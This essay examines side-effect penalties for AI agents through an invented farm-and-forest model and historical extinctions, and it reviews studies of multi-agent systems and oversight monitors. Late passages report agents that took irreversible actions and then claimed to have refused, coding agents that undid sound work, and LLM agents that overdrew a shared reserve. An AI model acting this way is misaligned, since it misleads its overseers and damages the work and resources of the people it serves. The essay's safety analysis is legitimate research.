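The numbers in this example are invented. An agent runs a farm for profit. It has 100 hectares of existing fields and 1,000 hectares of forest, home to 100 species that live nowhere else. Every hectare it farms, whether existing field or cleared forest, earns $1,000. The number of species that clearing eventually eliminates follows the species-area relation with z = 0.25, so clearing the first hectare eliminates an expected 100 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.025 species, and each later hectare eliminates more. Spray drifting from existing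 fields eliminates an expected 0.005 species per hectare farmed. The designer subtracts λ dollars from the agent's objective for each species the agent expects to be lost.

A hectare of farmland earns $1,000 in profit. The penalty for clearing the first hectare of forest is 0.025λ, so the agent clears no forest once λ reaches $40,000. Below that, it clears forest until the penalty on the next hectare equals the profit, which leaves a share of (λ/40,000)^(4/3) standing. The penalty for farming a hectare of the existing fields is 0.005λ, so once λ reaches $200,000 the agent stops farming altogether and does no useful work.

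| λ (dollars per species) | Forest cleared (hectares) | Species lost through clearing | Existing fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | Farmed |
| 10,000 | 843 | 37 | Farmed |
| 20,000 | 603 | 21 | Farmed |
| 30,000 | 319 | 9 | Farmed |
| 40,000 to 200,000 | 0 | 0 | Farmed |
| Above 200,000 | 0 | 0 | Idle |

In this example λ works like a tax on pollution. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a corrective tax set below the true cost of the harm leaves part of it unpriced. In the rows between zero and $40,000, λ likewise leaves part of the harm to species unpriced.

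Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty can also have the same effect as a constraint. Setting λ at $20,000 has the same result as forbidding the agent to clear more than 603 hectares. But the results differ when prices change. If the profit triples to $3,000 a hectare, λ must reach $120,000 to stop all clearing. An agent with λ at $50,000, which previously cleared nothing, now clears 689 hectares and eliminates 25 species, whereas a fixed limit would still hold.

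Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated this problem in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted to cap the task reward at a level that is fairly easy to reach, so that no gain could justify a large impact. If the farm agent got no reward for profits above $100,000, it could earn the full reward from its existing fields and would have no reason to clear forest. But few farm owners would want an agent with no reason to pursue profits above that limit.

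### Harm that the agent cannot predict

A farmer who gave a sick cow diclofenac in 1995 expected the cow to get better. An agent in the farmer's place would have predicted the same number of vultures with or without the injection, so the penalty would have been zero for every value of λ.

A longer list of things to protect would not have prevented the vulture deaths. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world with billions of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that an agent could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. The list could have included vulture numbers, but the agent estimates how its actions will change each feature, and in 1995 no estimate would have linked a cattle painkiller to dead birds.

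After 2004, even a modest λ would have made the agent switch to meloxicam. The post-mortems on the vultures made that possible, and no side-effect penalty would have given a farmer any reason to carry them out.

### Many agents with a small share each

The farm agent controlled the whole forest. Suppose instead that ten agents each own 100 hectares, all with λ at $30,000, and each assumes that the other nine will leave their trees standing. Each expects to eliminate 2.6 species by clearing its land, for a penalty of about $78,000 against a profit of $100,000, so all ten clear their land. Together they destroy the whole forest and all 100 species, although their separate estimates add up to only 26. A single owner with the same λ would have cleared 319 hectares and lost nine species.

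Their estimates are too low because each hectare matters more as the forest shrinks. A fixed charge for each dead animal does not have this flaw, since each crew would pay for exactly the vaquitas it killed, however many boats were fishing. Relative reachability instead penalizes lost possibilities. If 500 boats killed 50 vaquitas a year between them (again, invented numbers), each boat would kill one every ten years on average, and no crew could save the species by staying in port.

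*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in groups of language-model agents. Four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve that refilled along a logistic curve, like the deer population in the hunting model. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity supply and could not communicate with the others. The reserve lasted when total demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent higher, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate. The reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest within five to seven rounds, and the agents later ran short of power.

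Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even four users who cared only about their own supply would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The language models acted as if they cared much less about the future, like the whale owner with a high discount rate.

Larger groups can do worse than smaller ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games in which selfish play benefits the individual but harms the group. They then simulated users who copied whichever kind of agent earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent), groups of four scored between 57 and 91 per cent, and groups of 64 between 4 and 23 per cent. These were simple games with two choices per round, so the percentages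 are not forecasts.

Harm can also build up from acts that nobody would think of penalising. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of an AI model that explains a computer system, interprets its logs and adapts existing code. Each piece of help is acceptable, but together they can make an attack feasible.

### Late losses and paper gains

Extinction debt weakens any penalty charged only when a species disappears, because that can happen long after its habitat is cleared. Suppose the farm agent has λ at $50,000 and discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. A species that will vanish in a century then costs the agent about $300 today, so it clears almost the whole forest.

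The designer can avoid this by charging for the expected loss as soon as the trees come down, as the farm example does. The penalty is then only as accurate as the forecast. If the true value of z is 0.5, an agent with λ at $30,000 that expects to lose nine species will lose 17.

Adjusting λ automatically, as Overman and Bayati do, would make matters worse. If each harmless decision lowers λ by 0.005, as in the earlier example, 400 decisions without a recorded extinction would reduce it from 2 to zero while the forest's extinction debt grew.

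Offsets create a different loophole. Suppose the designer penalises only net loss, and the farm agent can earn a credit of 0.025 species by paying $100 to protect a hectare elsewhere. When λ is $50,000, clearing the first hectare then costs $100 instead of $1,250. The agent keeps clearing until it would have to protect ten hectares to offset each further hectare. By then, 95 per cent of the forest is gone. If nobody was going to clear the protected land, as seems to have been true of much of the land in Victoria's offset scheme, the credits prevent no loss.

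The two AI formulas prevent this trade, because neither lets a gain cancel a loss. But both compare the agent's action with a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent that expects a neighbour to clear the forest anyway predicts that its own clearing will make no difference, so it incurs no penalty. Ten neighbours who all expect this of one another could destroy the forest without penalty.

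### When the killing is the job

A side-effect penalty is not meant to prevent the task itself. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent making an omelette still has to break eggs. Such a penalty would not have protected wolves from a legislature that wanted none, because the legislature would have set λ, the weight of the penalty, low enough to let hunters kill them all. Turner and colleagues say that λ can loosely be read as the designer's doubt about whether the reward is right, and Montana's ranchers had few doubts about wanting wolves gone.

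Much therefore depends on the goal the designer specifies. If China had rewarded an agent for reducing the number of sparrows, killing them would have been the task, but if it had rewarded the agent for grain, killing sparrows would have been a means and the plague of insects a side effect. An agent rewarded for grain could have expected the campaign to backfire if it knew what sparrows eat. Similarly, an agent that Tasmanian farmers rewarded for living sheep would have had little reason to exterminate the thylacine, which caused few of the losses, while an agent that earned a pound per thylacine carcass would have had a strong reason to.

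Killing for use is a mixed case, because a whaler has to kill whales but does not have to exterminate them. In the earlier example, the owner of 30,000 whales, each worth $10,000, does best to sell them all when the discount rate is 10 per cent. Leaving 1,000 alive would cost the owner at most $10 million. A slightly larger penalty on extinction would save those 1,000 whales but not the other 29,000.

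### Four design lessons, tested

When many parties cause harm together, the obvious remedy is a shared limit, like the potential biological removal that American law sets for marine mammals. But a very low limit cannot be divided among them. For seven vaquitas, the formula would allow 0.014 deaths a year across hundreds of boats, so in practice the limit means banning the nets.

Agents might also set limits for themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents shared a simulated fishery and voted on rules written as code. When the lake could feed all five, making rules raised the proportion of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, although this could be chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. When it could not, the proportion was zero without rules and 2.5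 per cent with them. The agents often proposed removing a member so that the rest could survive, then voted the proposal down. Starting with a reserve of 100 units of fish raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents shared it out. The agents did worst when there was not enough to go round, which is when rare species most need limits.

How a designer presents a limit matters too. In Abdullah X's (2026) experiment on shared capacity, reported in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, telling agents the size of an existing cap changed how much they requested, and some aimed for the cap. A limit also has to bind everyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent that holds back will quickly lose out to others that do not, as a careful fisher does under open access.

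In pest control, a preference for reversible steps would have favored releasing sterile male screwworms over releasing predatory snails on Moorea. Sterile males die without young, so governments can end the experiment by releasing no more. The snails bred, and nobody could remove them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) similarly proposes sorting AI agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them. But the test has to cover an action's consequences too. Each dose of diclofenac looks reversible because the cow soon clears it, yet India's vultures, which the drug poisoned, have not recovered.

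Outside monitoring can catch harm that no single agent would detect. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, studied robots that do no harm alone but damage coral when several carry chemical samples past it together. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty and how much lower it could have been if each robot had carried something else. Robots that could have reduced the harm most get the largest share of the blame. In a trial with two real robots, this method cut the rate of harmful situations from 40 to 10 per cent. Another method, in which each robot weighed its own task against the shared penalty, raised the rate to 47 per cent because each robot was responsible for less and did less to avoid harm.

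The monitor in that trial already had information that the chemicals harmed coral, and that kind of information was missing for vultures. The robots also prioritized their tasks over avoiding harm. A monitor with the same priorities in the Gulf of California would have protected vaquitas only when doing so did not reduce the shrimp catch.

Agents should also ask before making a large change. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to consult the designer instead of weighing it against the reward. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests a simple version on coding agents that users had wrongly accused of making mistakes. A program blocked deletions and reversals until the agent produced evidence for them or a user confirmed a second time. This cut the amount of sound work agents undid by about 72 per cent. The check has to come from a program because agents do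 not reliably stop themselves. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes some that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Asking about harm to wildlife beforehand prevents it only if someone knows the answer and the person in charge listens. Biologists had objected to the same snail in Hawaii before it was released on Moorea, so asking might have saved Moorea's tree snails. Mao heard Zhu Xi's warning about sparrows but went ahead with killing them. In 1995 nobody knew enough to answer a question about the risk to vultures.

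### Concern or law instead

Critics of impact penalties could reply that they are a laborious imitation of something simpler, an agent that cares about whoever its actions affect. Any useful measure of impact needs a list of what matters. *Low impact agency* illustrates this with an AI that discovers its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. A measure based on displaced mass would rate killing everyone as trivial by comparison. A designer who has to explain to the agent why people matter more than orbits is already teaching it values.

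Someone who cares about vultures will also investigate when they start dying, whereas a penalty for predicted harm gives an agent no reason to look. But concern did not protect the vultures before anyone knew the cause, and designers do not yet know how to give an AI reliable concern. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) notes that its own approach has this limit, since knowing how an agent should trade its goal against side effects does not tell anyone how to make a real AI want to do so.

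Others would rely on enforceable law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual economic remedies for harm to outsiders, liability after the damage and regulation before it. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it, which was impossible with vultures because they fed at many carcasses over a wide area. Regulation works without identifying the culprit. India's ban on diclofenac, the cattle drug that poisoned the vultures, applied to every farmer, whether or not their cattle had caused any deaths.

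A law still needs enforcement, as the failure of the passenger pigeon laws and Mexico's gillnet bans showed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences as the conditions for success, based on research into fisheries and pastures that people have sustained.

Law also settles who chooses λ, a decision the formulas leave to the designer. The owner of the hypothetical farm earns an extra $1 million if λ is zero and nothing extra if it is $40,000. Unless the owner cares about the forest or a regulator requires a positive λ, the agent will run with λ set to zero.
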